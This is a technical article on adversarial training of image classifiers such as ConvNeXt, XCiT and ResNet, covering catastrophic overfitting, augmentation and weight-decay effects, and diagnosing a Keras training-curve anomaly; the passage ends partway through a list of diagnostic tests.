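$$\text{FOSC} = \varepsilon\|g\|_1 - \delta\cdot g$$

FOSC is how much further the loss could rise within the permitted set if the gradient stayed the same. Suppose the radius is 8 and the gradient for two pixel values is (0.1, −0.2). A perturbation of (8, −8) has a FOSC of $2.4 - 2.4 = 0$, because both values have already moved as far uphill as the radius allows. For (8, 8) it is $2.4 + 0.8 = 3.2$, so either the attack has stopped at a poor point or the gradient keeps changing direction.

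In the failed runs, FOSC rose sharply while the PGD-10 curve barely changed. However, FOSC is zero when the gradient is zero, so it can't detect masking like that in the earlier cat-and-dog example. It takes little compute and is useful for flagging possible failures during training, but a final test still needs an attack such as Square Attack.

Some runs recovered without intervention. In one, FOSC dropped to nearly zero at epoch 142 while clean training accuracy dipped slightly. Li and colleagues suggest that a difficult batch caused an unusually large weight update, which moved the network out of the region where its gradients were misleading.

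Their remedy imitates this by adding random noise to the images in the first ten batches of an epoch if FOSC exceeded a threshold after the previous one. It also excludes the suspicious checkpoint from selection. Across the seeds that had failed, average AutoAttack accuracy rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in ordinary runs. PGD-10 accuracy, which had been misleadingly high, fell from 27.6% to 24.5%. Adversarial weight perturbation, which works well against robust overfitting, did not solve this problem.

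### A larger transformer misjudged by PGD-10

A validation attack can also rank two networks incorrectly without such a severe failure. Debenedetti and colleagues trained two sizes of XCiT, a type of vision transformer, on ImageNet with one-step FGSM. XCiT-L12 has 104 million parameters and XCiT-M12 has 46 million. The results are the percentages of the 5,000 RobustBench test images that each network classified correctly at 4/255.

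| Network | Attack steps in training | PGD-10 | APGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-M12 | 1 | 51.50 | 47.58 | 45.24 |
| XCiT-L12 | 1 | 52.22 | 46.14 | 43.78 |
| XCiT-L12 | 2 | – | – | 47.60 |

The larger network led XCiT-M12 by 0.7 points, or 36 images, under PGD-10 but trailed it by 1.4 points under the stronger APGD attack. The one-step attack had apparently become too weak to train the larger network well, but this wasn't catastrophic overfitting, since the network kept most of its robustness. Retraining it with two steps raised its AutoAttack accuracy by 3.8 points and put it ahead of XCiT-M12. That comparison favours the larger network, because XCiT-M12 still had only one-step training.

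## Why ConvNeXt and vision transformers can fail to train

In standard training, ConvNeXt-T reaches 82.1% accuracy on ImageNet. When Debenedetti and colleagues trained it adversarially with its usual augmentation and weight decay, its accuracy was only 0.08%, about the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. With a lighter training recipe, the same network reached 71.64% clean and 44.44% robust accuracy, so the architecture itself doesn't prevent adversarial training. Some vision transformers have collapsed similarly. The main suspected causes are the heavy augmentation in these networks' usual recipes and their random initial weights.

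### How ConvNeXt differs from ResNet

To design ConvNeXt, Liu and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 and changed it step by step towards the design of the Swin Transformer, a vision transformer that lowers the image resolution in stages. Before changing the architecture, they trained the network with a recipe close to those used for transformers, which raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. The changes to the architecture then raised it to 82.0%.

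The table lists the main differences. The stride is the number of pixels a filter moves between outputs. A depthwise convolution filters each channel separately, and 1×1 convolutions mix the channels. The last column shows whether any experiment described below varied that part on its own in adversarial training.

| Part | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-T | Tested separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem | 7×7 convolution with stride 2, then pooling | 4×4 convolution with stride 4 | yes |
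| Spatial filters | 3×3, across all channels | 7×7, depthwise | depthwise yes, 7×7 no |
| Normalization | batch normalization | layer normalization | yes |
| Activation | ReLU | GELU | yes |
| Layer scale | none | starts at 0.000001 | yes |
| Stochastic depth | none | rate of 0.1 | no |
| Augmentation | light | heavy | yes |

The ConvNeXt stem splits the image into separate 4×4 patches, while the ResNet stem processes overlapping regions. ConvNeXt also has only one activation and one normalization layer per block, fewer than ResNet.

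The ConvNeXt recipe trains for 300 epochs with AdamW. This optimizer scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. It also shrinks the weights slightly at every step, by an amount that depends on a setting called weight decay, here 0.05. Heavy augmentation consists of four methods:

- MixUp blends two images and their labels. A blend of 60% dog and 40% cat gets a label with probability 0.6 for dog and 0.4 for cat.
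- CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and mixes the labels in proportion to the areas.
- RandAugment applies randomly chosen changes, such as rotation or a shift in brightness.
- Random Erasing covers a random rectangle with zeros or noise.

### What these parts could do under attack

GELU could make the gradient more useful to the attack. The slope of a ReLU unit jumps from 0 to 1 when its input passes zero, so a small change to the image can switch many slopes on or off. The gradient at the start of an attack step then poorly predicts the loss at the end of the step. GELU computes $x\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and its slope changes smoothly, rising only from 0.42 to 0.58 between inputs of −0.1 and 0.1. Debenedetti and colleagues cite a hypothesis by Xie and colleagues (2020) that smooth activations help because they make the inner maximization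 easier.

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the features and divides by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.1, a change of 0.05 in one feature becomes roughly 0.5, so the layer can magnify an attack where the features vary little. But layer normalization also helps keep training stable. When Liu and colleagues moved ConvNeXt's downsampling into separate layers, even standard training diverged until they added normalization layers wherever the resolution changed.

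The effect of the depthwise filters is harder to predict. A 7×7 depthwise filter adds up 49 values, while a 3×3 filter across 64 channels adds up 576. By the argument for linear scores, an attack could shift the output of the 3×3 filter further. However, the 1×1 convolutions in ConvNeXt also add up values from many channels, so a whole ConvNeXt block could be more or less sensitive to an attack than a block of ordinary 3×3 filters.

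Layer scale multiplies the output of each block by a learned factor for each channel. If $F$ is the block and $\gamma$ the factor, the features change from $x$ to

$$x + \gamma F(x)$$

With $\gamma$ at one millionth, each block initially leaves both its input and the gradient almost unchanged. At first, the prediction depends almost entirely on the stem, the three downsampling layers and the final classifier. An untrained ConvNeXt therefore has to learn to use its blocks while training on adversarial examples. A pre-trained network skips this phase, because the $\gamma$ factors must have grown during standard training for the blocks to contribute. None of the experiments here tests whether this difference matters for the collapse.

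Stochastic depth can change the network between attack steps, as noted earlier, but no experiment here compares runs with and without it.

Heavy augmentation may weaken the training signal early on. When a network gives every class about the same probability, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is close to the predicted probabilities minus the label. The length of this gradient is about 1 for an ordinary label but 0.72 for a label that blends two classes 60/40. An attack also weakens the early gradients, as the previous section explained, so the two effects could add up.

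### ConvNeXt's collapse under its original recipe

Debenedetti and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-T from random weights for 110 epochs, using FGSM with a random start at radius 4/255. With heavy augmentation and a weight decay of 0.05, the network classified only four of the 5,000 test images correctly. It got the same number right with and without an attack, which suggests that it assigned every image to the same class. Increasing the radius gradually at the start of training did not prevent this failure.

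Their light recipe uses ten epochs of radius warm-up, only basic augmentation (random crops, horizontal flips and small colour changes), and a weight decay of 0.5, ten times the usual value. When they trained against ℓ2 attacks of radius 3, the original recipe failed again, while the light one gave ConvNeXt-T 70.58% clean and 41.44% robust accuracy. The collapse is therefore not specific to ℓ∞ attacks.

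This comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the successful run had both lighter augmentation and a higher weight decay. Singh and colleagues also trained ConvNeXt-T from random weights, but they kept the weight decay at 0.05 and used only random crops. The model reached 64.0% clean and 37.1% robust accuracy in 50 epochs, so ConvNeXt doesn't need the higher weight decay to avoid collapse. When they tried heavy augmentation from random weights, training failed. They give no figures or settings for the failed run, but if only the augmentation changed, it was enough to cause the failure.

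### Transformers under the heavy and light recipes

Debenedetti and colleagues also compared the two recipes on three transformer-like networks. DeiT-S is a small vision transformer with ordinary attention between patches. XCiT-S12 uses attention between feature channels and adds some convolutions. PoolFormer-M12 replaces attention with averaging over neighbouring patches. All the networks in the table started from random weights. Each cell gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, both in percent.

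| Network | Parameters (millions) | Heavy recipe | Light recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 26 | 71.68 / 28.70 | 72.34 / 41.78 |
| DeiT-S | 22 | 66.30 / 32.70 | 66.80 / 37.90 |
| PoolFormer-M12 | 22 | 65.88 / 34.08 | 66.16 / 34.72 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 | 0.08 / 0.08 | 71.64 / 44.44 |

In adversarial training, only ConvNeXt-T collapsed under the heavy recipe, but all four networks did better with the light one. In standard training, all four had higher clean accuracy with the heavy recipe.

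A weight decay of 0.5 gave the best XCiT but caused PoolFormer's training to collapse, so PoolFormer's run with lighter augmentation kept the weight decay at 0.05. The lighter augmentation raised PoolFormer's robust accuracy by only 0.6 points, or about 30 test images.

For XCiT-S12, Debenedetti and colleagues introduced the parts of the light recipe one at a time:

| Recipe | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Change in robust accuracy |
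|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy augmentation, weight decay 0.05 | 71.68 | 28.70 | – |
| + radius warm-up | 71.98 | 29.36 | +0.66 |
| + light augmentation | 71.70 | 38.78 | +9.42 |
| + weight decay 0.5 | 72.34 | 41.78 | +3.00 |

Lighter augmentation accounts for most of the gain. Clean accuracy hardly changed, so monitoring it alone would have missed the 13-point difference in robustness. The gain from higher weight decay was shown only with light augmentation, because no run combined it with heavy augmentation. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that stronger weight decay helps because it replaces some of the regularization that heavy augmentation had provided.

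To find the best augmentation, they had first tested all 16 combinations of the four heavy methods on a tiny XCiT with 3 million parameters, trained on 100 ImageNet classes. These are five of the results, with robust accuracy measured under APGD:

| Methods added to basic augmentation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.78 | 39.22 |
| Random Erasing | 67.28 | 39.22 |
| MixUp | 61.04 | 38.56 |
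| RandAugment | 65.34 | 37.64 |
| All four | 56.64 | 35.38 |

MixUp lowered clean accuracy much more than RandAugment did, but it lowered robust accuracy less. Random Erasing seemed harmless here, but on the full ImageNet, adding it to the light recipe lowered the robust accuracy of XCiT-S12 from 41.78% to 40.60%.

Heavy augmentation may have hurt XCiT partly by making the training attack less effective. Debenedetti and colleagues compared the loss after a short attack with the loss after 200 PGD steps. If one step raises the loss to 1.8 and 200 steps raise it to 2.0, the one-step attack falls short by 10%. The shortfall was much larger for XCiT trained with heavy augmentation than with the light recipe. One-step attacks were also highly effective against ConvNeXt-T trained with the light recipe. A network trained on weak attacks will probably be less robust to strong ones, but this measurement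 alone can't show whether the weak attacks caused the lower robustness or something else caused both.

### The DeiT runs that did and didn't collapse

Debenedetti and colleagues report that Bai and colleagues (2021) saw DeiT-S collapse in adversarial training with heavy augmentation. Removing the augmentation without changing the weight decay prevented the collapse but gave disappointing results. Bai and colleagues instead strengthened the augmentation over the first ten epochs and reached 66.50% clean and 35.50% robust accuracy.

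Debenedetti and colleagues trained the same network with heavy augmentation from the beginning, and it did not collapse. It reached 32.70% robust accuracy, lower than with the gradual schedule but far above chance. They suspect the difference came from the learning rate, which they raised to its peak over ten epochs instead of five.

If so, a small change in the first few epochs can decide whether a run collapses. The gradual augmentation schedule also suggests that the early epochs are critical, because the network trained on fully augmented images after epoch ten without failing. A larger radius can make a stable recipe fail. XCiT-S12 trained with the heavy recipe at 4/255 but failed to train with it at 8/255. Debenedetti and colleagues then added radius warm-up and obtained a usable model.

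### Heavy augmentation after clean pre-training

Singh and colleagues found that heavy augmentation can help adversarial training if the network starts from the weights of a standard classifier. They trained ConvNeXt-T against two-step APGD in four stages, each adding one change to the previous set-up. The table shows accuracy in percent for the original patch stem and a convolutional stem. Robust accuracy was measured under AutoAttack at 4/255.

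| Set-up | Patch stem, clean | Patch stem, robust | Convolutional stem, clean | Convolutional stem, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, random crops, 50 epochs | 64.0 | 37.1 | 64.2 | 37.6 |
| + clean pre-training | 69.4 | 41.6 | 69.1 | 42.2 |
| + heavy augmentation | 71.0 | 46.5 | 69.1 | 47.5 |
| + 300 epochs instead of 50 | 72.4 | 48.6 | 72.7 | 49.5 |

Clean pre-training added about 4.5 points of robust accuracy and 5 points of clean accuracy. Heavy augmentation then added about 5 more points of robust accuracy, although the same augmentation had made training from random weights fail.

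The pre-trained weights came from standard training on the same ImageNet images, so the gain did not require new data. Weights pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection, gave similar robust accuracy. After 50 epochs, ConvNeXt-T reached 46.7% with the ImageNet-21k weights and 46.5% with the ImageNet weights. After 300 epochs, it reached 48.3% and 48.6%, respectively.

Pre-training requires extra computation. Singh and colleagues count 150 pairs of forward and backward passes per image for their 50-epoch run and 220 for the ConvNeXt-T of Debenedetti and colleagues. These counts leave out standard training, which takes 300 epochs in the recipe of Liu and colleagues, adding 300 more pairs. Pre-training therefore saves computation only for someone who can download the weights. The extra training may account for some of the gain in accuracy, but it is less likely to explain why the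 run from random weights failed altogether.

Heavy augmentation did not help every pre-trained network. The next table compares its effect on robust accuracy after 50 epochs. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S keeps ConvNeXt's blocks but, like a vision transformer, cuts the image into 16×16 patches and then stays at one resolution.

| Pre-trained network | Random crops | Heavy augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 41.6 | 46.5 |
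| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 42.2 | 47.5 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 38.9 | 38.5 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| ViT-S | 39.1 | 39.2 |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 44.3 | 44.0 |

ViT-S has the same architecture as DeiT-S. Heavy augmentation alone changed the robust accuracy of the ViT and isotropic networks by less than half a point. Training for 300 epochs with heavy augmentation raised it by 4 to 6 points, and Singh and colleagues conclude that these networks need more epochs to benefit from the augmentation. But they did not run 300 epochs with light augmentation, so the longer training might have helped just as much without heavy augmentation.

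They also tested the basic augmentation of Debenedetti and colleagues on two pre-trained networks with convolutional stems. ConvNeXt-T reached 45.3% robust accuracy, between its results with random crops alone and with heavy augmentation. ViT-S reached 43.6%, slightly below its results with either. The best augmentation thus depends on both the network and the starting weights.

### Limited capacity or a bad starting point

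Debenedetti and colleagues attribute ConvNeXt's collapse to a lack of capacity. Adversarial training requires more capacity than standard training because the network has to classify every permitted version of an image correctly. In their view, heavy augmentation uses up more capacity without an equivalent benefit for new images.

Singh and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with this explanation. Their pre-trained ConvNeXt-T had the same number of parameters as the network that collapsed, and it learned to classify heavily augmented images under a stronger, two-step attack. A network that lacked the capacity for this task could not have learned it from any initial weights.

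A simple shortage of capacity doesn't fit the sizes of the other networks either. ConvNeXt-T had the most parameters of the four networks that Debenedetti and colleagues trained with both recipes, yet only it collapsed under heavy augmentation. Parameter count is, however, a crude measure of capacity.

Singh and colleagues favour the explanation that random weights are a bad starting point for adversarial training, which is a difficult optimization problem. A network that already classifies unaltered images well starts with a much lower loss. This explains why the same network can fail from random weights and succeed from pre-trained ones. It also fits the DeiT runs, where a slower start was apparently enough to prevent collapse.

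ConvNeXt-T trained successfully from random weights when augmentation was light, so the collapse seems to require both random weights and heavy augmentation. Network size may also matter, since a larger network might be able to lower the loss in the early epochs where a smaller one gets stuck. Singh and colleagues mention that Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2023) successfully trained the much larger ViT-B with heavy augmentation. However, that run lasted 300 epochs and raised the learning rate more gradually, so size may not have been the reason it succeeded.

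Pre-training also changes more than the starting loss. The downloaded ConvNeXt weights come from training with heavy augmentation, so the network has already learned to handle blended and partly covered images. To separate this effect from the general benefit of a good start, one could pre-train one ConvNeXt with light augmentation and another with heavy augmentation, then train both adversarially with heavy augmentation. If both trained successfully, pre-training on such images would not be necessary.

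### Conflicting results on weight decay

Singh and colleagues write that varying the weight decay around its default of 0.05 does not affect robustness, but their results contradict this. The table shows robust accuracy after 50 epochs with clean pre-training and heavy augmentation.

| Network | Weight decay 0.005 | Weight decay 0.05 | Weight decay 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 44.0 | 44.0 | 37.2 |
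| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 47.2 | 47.5 | 27.5 |

Lowering the weight decay made almost no difference, but raising it to 0.5 reduced ConvNeXt's accuracy by 20 points. Debenedetti and colleagues had recommended 0.5, and their ConvNeXt-T reached 44.44% with it.

The learning rates don't explain the conflict, because weight decay shrank the weights more slowly in the set-up where it did more damage. At each step, AdamW multiplies the weights by one minus the product of the learning rate and the weight decay, before adding the update from the gradient. With a weight decay of 0.5, at the peak learning rate, this shrinking alone would remove almost half of a weight's size per epoch in the set-up of Debenedetti and colleagues, and a little over a third in that of Singh and colleagues.

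Training may fail because of the starting weights. Strong weight decay can quickly erase what a pre-trained network has learned, whereas a randomly initialized network has not yet learned anything to erase. Another possible reason is that heavy augmentation and strong weight decay together regularize the network too much. No experiment here varies the starting weights and the augmentation separately at a weight decay of 0.5, so either reason could be right.

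Training a robust ConvNeXt doesn't require a higher weight decay. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, trained ConvNeXt-T for 100 epochs from clean pre-trained weights, with light augmentation and a weight decay of 0.05. The model had 70.7% clean and 46.2% robust accuracy on 1,000 test images, close to the 71.0% and 46.5% that Singh and colleagues reached with heavy augmentation in half as many epochs. Clean pre-training therefore makes heavy augmentation possible but not essential.

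### The convolutional stem

Singh and colleagues replaced ConvNeXt's patch stem with two 3×3 convolutions, each with stride 2 and followed by layer normalization and GELU. Each output of the new stem depends on a 7×7 region of the image, and neighbouring regions overlap because they are only four pixels apart. The change added 0.1% to the parameters and 2.9% to the computation. For ViT-S, whose patches are 16×16, they used four such convolutions, which added 8.1% to the computation.

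The idea of using a convolutional stem came from Xiao and colleagues (2021), who found that it made the standard training of vision transformers more stable. In adversarial training, the stem raised the robust accuracy of ViT-S by 2.6 points from random weights and by about 5 points after pre-training on clean images. ConvNeXt-T gained only 0.5 to 1 point. The stem's overlapping convolutions probably matter more for ViT-S because its patches are much larger than ConvNeXt-T's.

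The benefit for ConvNeXt is mainly against attacks not used in training. The table shows the accuracy of ConvNeXt-T under ℓ2 attacks of radius 2 after training only against ℓ∞ attacks.

| Set-up | Patch stem | Convolutional stem |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, random crops, 50 epochs | 28.9 | 40.2 |
| + clean pre-training | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| + heavy augmentation | 38.1 | 47.8 |
| + 300 epochs instead of 50 | 38.0 | 48.4 |

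Heavy augmentation raised both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 robustness with the convolutional stem, but with the patch stem it raised ℓ∞ robustness and lowered ℓ2 robustness. The two stems did equally well after clean pre-training with random crops, so the convolutional stem's advantage depends on the rest of the training recipe.

The size of the first filter seems to matter for ℓ2 robustness. Stems with two stride-2 convolutions reached an ℓ2 accuracy of 38.8% with a 7×7 first filter, 44.2% with a 5×5 filter and 47.8% with a 3×3 filter. These stems started from random weights, while the rest of the network was pre-trained. When Singh and colleagues fully pre-trained the networks with 5×5 and 3×3 filters, the difference between them almost disappeared. Part of the effect may come from how easily a new stem adapts to a pre-trained network.

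It is unclear whether the convolutional stem would prevent ConvNeXt's collapse. Singh and colleagues report that heavy augmentation failed for "a ConvNeXt" starting from random weights, but they don't say which stem it had. Debenedetti and colleagues successfully trained DeiT-S, which has a patch stem, with heavy augmentation, so a patch stem doesn't always lead to collapse.

### From ResNet to ConvNeXt under attack

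Croce and Hein repeated the sequence of changes that turns ResNet-50 into ConvNeXt-T, using adversarial training. They gave each network standard training, then 16 epochs of adversarial training with plain FGSM at radius 4/255. They measured robust accuracy at radius 4/255 for ℓ∞ and radius 2 for ℓ2, using the APGD attacks from AutoAttack. In the table, a plus sign means the row adds a change to the row above.

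| Network | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7 | 28.1 | 16.7 |
| ResNet-50 with GELU only | 61.8 | 29.6 | 13.6 |
| ResNet-50 with patch stem only | 61.4 | 27.4 | 35.4 |
| ResNet-50 with patch stem and GELU | 64.4 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| + depthwise convolutions and more channels | 64.6 | 35.0 | 38.2 |
| + ConvNeXt's number of blocks per stage | 66.3 | 35.5 | 39.3 |
| + blocks that widen in the middle | 66.0 | 33.3 | 28.9 |
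| + fewer activations and normalization layers | 64.6 | 31.5 | 37.0 |
| + layer normalization | 62.6 | 34.0 | 39.2 |
| + separate downsampling layers | 64.1 | 34.4 | 37.7 |
| Complete ConvNeXt-T design except layer scale | 65.2 | 36.5 | 36.7 |
| Complete design with layer scale | 65.2 | 37.9 | 29.5 |

A smooth activation such as GELU improves robustness, but how much depends on the rest of the architecture. GELU alone added 1.5 points of ℓ∞ robustness and the patch stem alone reduced it by 0.7, but together they added 5.3. Liu and colleagues found that replacing ReLU with GELU in standard training left accuracy unchanged at 80.6%, so this benefit would not have shown up in standard accuracy.

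Replacing batch normalization with layer normalization raised ℓ∞ robustness by 2.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.0. The version with batch normalization also trained successfully, so batch normalization doesn't prevent adversarial training. But this is a single comparison, made after other changes had removed most of the normalization layers, and it may not apply to an ordinary ResNet.

Layer scale raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points under ℓ∞ attacks but lowered it by 7.2 points under ℓ2 attacks. Differences as small as the first are uncertain, because Croce and Hein used 1,000 test images, which gives each result a standard error of about 1.5 points. Testing all the networks on the same images reduces the uncertainty of a comparison, but variation between training runs adds to it.

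The patch stem more than doubled the ℓ2 robustness of ResNet-50. Croce and Hein suggest that cutting the image into separate patches makes ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks more alike, because each part of the network processes fewer dimensions. For a filter with $d$ inputs, an ℓ∞ change of radius $\varepsilon$ can have an ℓ2 length of up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. The ResNet stem has 147 inputs per filter (7×7 positions in three colours), and the patch stem has 48. The convolutional stem of Singh and colleagues has overlapping filters but did even better under ℓ2 attacks, so separate patches can't be essential. Its first filters have only 27 inputs, which fits the idea that fewer inputs help.

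In longer runs, a few changes again accounted for most of ConvNeXt's advantage over ResNet. After up to 100 epochs from clean weights, a ResNet-50 with GELU had 36.7% robust accuracy. Adding the patch stem, depthwise convolutions and more channels raised it to 44.0%, compared with 46.2% for ConvNeXt-T. ConvNeXt's design therefore suits adversarial training once training is under way. But because all these networks started from clean weights, the experiments can't show which part of the design makes ConvNeXt vulnerable to collapse from random weights.

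### Catastrophic overfitting in the same networks

ConvNeXt can also suffer catastrophic overfitting, even at the small radius of 4/255. When Croce and Hein trained ConvNeXt-T and the modified ResNet-50 for 100 epochs with plain FGSM, both models lost their robustness. Croce and Hein prevented this by using up to two attack steps for ConvNeXt-T and up to three for the modified ResNet-50. The 16-epoch runs in the table used plain FGSM and kept their robustness, probably because they ended before overfitting began.

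A random start may be enough at this radius, since the ConvNeXt-T that Debenedetti and colleagues trained this way remained robust under AutoAttack. At 8/255, one step with a random start was not enough for their XCiT-S12. They observed what they call label leaking, in which the perturbation reveals the correct label, and switched to two steps. The resulting network had 63.46% clean accuracy and 25.00% robust accuracy at that radius.

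## Finding the cause of a strange training curve

A strange training curve can also come from a mistake in the code. A researcher asked about one example on a public help site. The researcher was using Keras, a neural network library, to train networks on ImageNet with an adaptation of free adversarial training, which uses the same backward pass to update the weights and the perturbation. DenseNet, MobileNet and ResNet models trained normally. With ConvNeXt, accuracy dropped to zero at the last of the 10,008 batches in every epoch, and an early-stopping rule then ended the run.

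The researcher reported using the same code and settings for every network. Changing the random seed, the size of the ConvNeXt and the radius didn't help. No one has answered the question, so every diagnosis below is an inference from the description and the posted code.

### One bad batch can't bring the average to zero

ConvNeXt's architecture alone is a weak explanation for the drop, because Singh and colleagues trained ConvNeXt successfully on ImageNet. The timing of the drop is also evidence against a failure of optimization, though that is a natural first suspicion because ConvNeXt can collapse in adversarial training.

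The accuracy that Keras displays during training is normally an average over the epoch so far. fchollet (2020), in *Customizing what happens in fit() with TensorFlow*, a guide from the Keras documentation, explains that the progress bar and the callbacks (functions that Keras runs at set points in training) both receive this average. Suppose it is 50% after 10,007 batches and the network gets every image in the last batch wrong. The new average is

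$$\frac{10{,}007 \times 50\% + 0\%}{10{,}008} = 49.995\%$$

Even if the average had been 100%, one more batch of the same size could have lowered it by only 0.01 percentage points. If the display really showed zero, something must have reset or overwritten the average.

Invalid weights don't explain the curve either. If an update turns the weights into NaN ("not a number"), the average loss becomes NaN immediately, but the average accuracy falls slowly because it still includes the earlier correct predictions. A run at 50% accuracy that broke halfway through an epoch would finish that epoch at about 25%. The next epoch would start with the same broken weights and stay near chance level. In the reported case, accuracy was evidently above zero again before each new drop, so the weights must have stayed valid, unless the code reloaded an earlier version.

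The last batch might be unusual, for instance because it contains only a few images. But a tiny batch should cause more trouble for ResNet than for ConvNeXt, because only ResNet uses batch normalization. Judging by the batch count, the last batch also may not be small. The full ImageNet training set has 1,281,167 images, which fill 10,009 batches of 128 and leave 15 images over. If the batch size was 128, which isn't given in the question, the run either used a slightly smaller set of images or stopped after a fixed number of steps, in which case the last batch would be full.

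### What happens to the metrics at the end of an epoch

If the user has supplied validation data, Keras runs validation after the last training batch and adds the results to the epoch's last progress line. A poor validation result would therefore appear at the moment the researcher describes. Keras marks validation results with the prefix "val_", but the researcher may have missed it and read the number as training accuracy. A poor validation result could also explain why training stopped, because early stopping in Keras monitors the validation loss by default and ends the run when that loss stops improving.

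Keras also resets the metrics when validation starts. According to fchollet's *Customizing what happens in fit()*, the TensorFlow edition of the same guide, Keras resets every metric listed in a model's `metrics` property at the start of each epoch and each evaluation. The posted code lists its loss and accuracy there and uses them for both training and validation. Keras computes the average of an empty metric as zero, so a plot or callback that read the accuracy just after a reset would show exactly zero, however well the network had learned.

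Reading the metrics at the wrong time would explain the exact zero, when it appears and the recovery in the next epoch. But the posted training step reads the metrics right after updating them, so the mistake would have to be in code that the question doesn't include.

The researcher seems to describe training accuracy, but Keras marks validation results with the prefix "val_". The researcher may have overlooked the prefix. Alternatively, because training and validation share the same metrics, the researcher may have plotted values read after validation had reset them.

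The more serious difficulty is that the missing update should produce zeros for every network, so the explanation works only if something else differed between the runs. The earlier networks may have run without validation data or with a different version of the code, or their early stopping may have monitored a training metric, so that nobody noticed the zeros. The missing update is a real fault and fits the curve best, but the posted code doesn't show why only ConvNeXt was affected.

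### How the code differs from free adversarial training

The posted code updates the weights five times on each batch. It starts each batch from the unaltered images and, after each update, moves every pixel value by 1 along the sign of the gradient. The algorithm of Shafahi and colleagues moves them by the full radius and carries the perturbation over to the next batch. The table shows the largest change to a pixel value at each weight update for a radius of 4 and five repeats.

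| Version | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 | Update 4 | Update 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posted code | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Published algorithm, after the first batch | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

One fifth of the updates in the posted code use unaltered images, and only one fifth use perturbations that can reach the full radius. After the fifth update, the code takes another step, cuts any change of 5 back to 4, and discards the result. The radius limit has no other effect, so raising the radius above 4 without changing the step size or the number of steps would leave training exactly the same. The researcher tried other radii but doesn't say which, so the lack of any change in the results may be weak evidence about the cause.

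The code also doesn't keep pixel values between 0 and 255, so a black pixel can fall to −4 and a white one can rise to 259. The published pseudocode likewise limits only the perturbation. Exceeding the range by 4 is unlikely to cause a sudden failure.

The number of weight updates could disrupt the learning-rate schedule. The published algorithm repeats each batch but runs fewer epochs to compensate. The posted code makes 50,040 updates per epoch, five for each batch. Schedules built into Keras optimizers count updates, so one planned around a single update per batch would run five times too fast. This might make ConvNeXt train badly, but it wouldn't make the average drop to zero at one batch and then recover.

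Repeating each batch five times is not unusual in itself. Shafahi and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with two, four, six and eight repeats at radius 2/255, and every version had 36% to 44% accuracy under 100-step PGD. At radius 4/255, four repeats gave 60.2% clean accuracy and 31.8% robust accuracy. Wong and colleagues reran the published code at this radius and measured 60.4% clean accuracy, and 31.1% robust accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts. A ResNet-50 trained with the posted code would probably have higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy, because its training perturbations are smaller on average.

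The researcher couldn't have seen this difference in the curves. The displayed training accuracy is an average over images with five different perturbation limits, so it is neither clean accuracy nor robust accuracy. The validation step uses only unaltered images, so it measures only clean accuracy.

### What a radius of 4 means after rescaling

A radius of 4 equals the usual 4/255 only if pixel values run from 0 to 255 when the attack changes them. Keras's version of ConvNeXt takes inputs in this range. Keras's *ConvNeXt Tiny, Small, Base, Large, XLarge* states that the model contains its own normalization layer, and TensorFlow's *tf.keras.applications.ConvNeXtTiny* lists this preprocessing as on by default. TensorFlow's *tf.keras.applications.convnext.preprocess_input* states that the separate preprocessing function does nothing and exists only for compatibility.

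Other networks and libraries rescale images before they reach the model. A user notes in *Normalization of Floats in TFLite* that Keras's preprocessing for MobileNet maps pixel values to between −1 and 1. A reply in *Input range for TorchVision with Batteries Included?* describes scaling images to between 0 and 1 and then normalizing them outside the model for the ConvNeXt in torchvision, an image library for PyTorch. If the attack runs on the rescaled images, its radius has to be rescaled too.

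| Pixel values when the attack runs | Radius 4, in levels out of 255 | Radius equal to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 4 | 4 |
| −1 to 1 | 510 | 0.031 |
| 0 to 1 | 1,020 | 0.016 |
| Normalized with ImageNet's mean and standard deviation | about 230 | about 0.07 |

If pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, the first step of size 1 could already turn a black pixel white, and without clipping, later steps would go far beyond white. No network could learn to recognize such images. Since MobileNet trained normally with the same radius, its pixel values probably ranged from 0 to 255 as well.

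A second possible mistake with ConvNeXt is rescaling the images to between 0 and 1 before its internal layer normalizes them. For red values, that layer subtracts about 124 and divides by about 58. Values from 0 to 255 end up between −2.1 and 2.2, but values from 0 to 1 end up between −2.12 and −2.10, which makes every image almost uniformly black. A network without internal normalization could still learn from images scaled to between 0 and 1, so this mistake can affect ConvNeXt alone.

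But if the training images had this problem, accuracy would be poor throughout the epoch. If only the validation images had it, the failure would appear at the end of each epoch, as in the question. Accuracy should then be near the chance level of 0.1%, though, so an exact zero still suggests a problem with the metrics.

### Short runs that would narrow down the cause

Four quick tests would separate most of these explanations without a full epoch of training:

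1. Evaluate a pre-trained ConvNeXt-T before any adversarial training. For a TensorFlow version of this network, sayakpaul, in *ConvNeXt TF*, lists 81.3% accuracy on ImageNet's validation images. A result of exactly zero would point to the metrics. A result near 0.1% would suggest wrongly scaled images or class labels in a different order.
2. Shorten the epoch to ten batches. If accuracy now drops to zero at batch 10, the images in batch 10,008 are not responsible. One bad batch out of ten could lower the average by only a tenth of its value.
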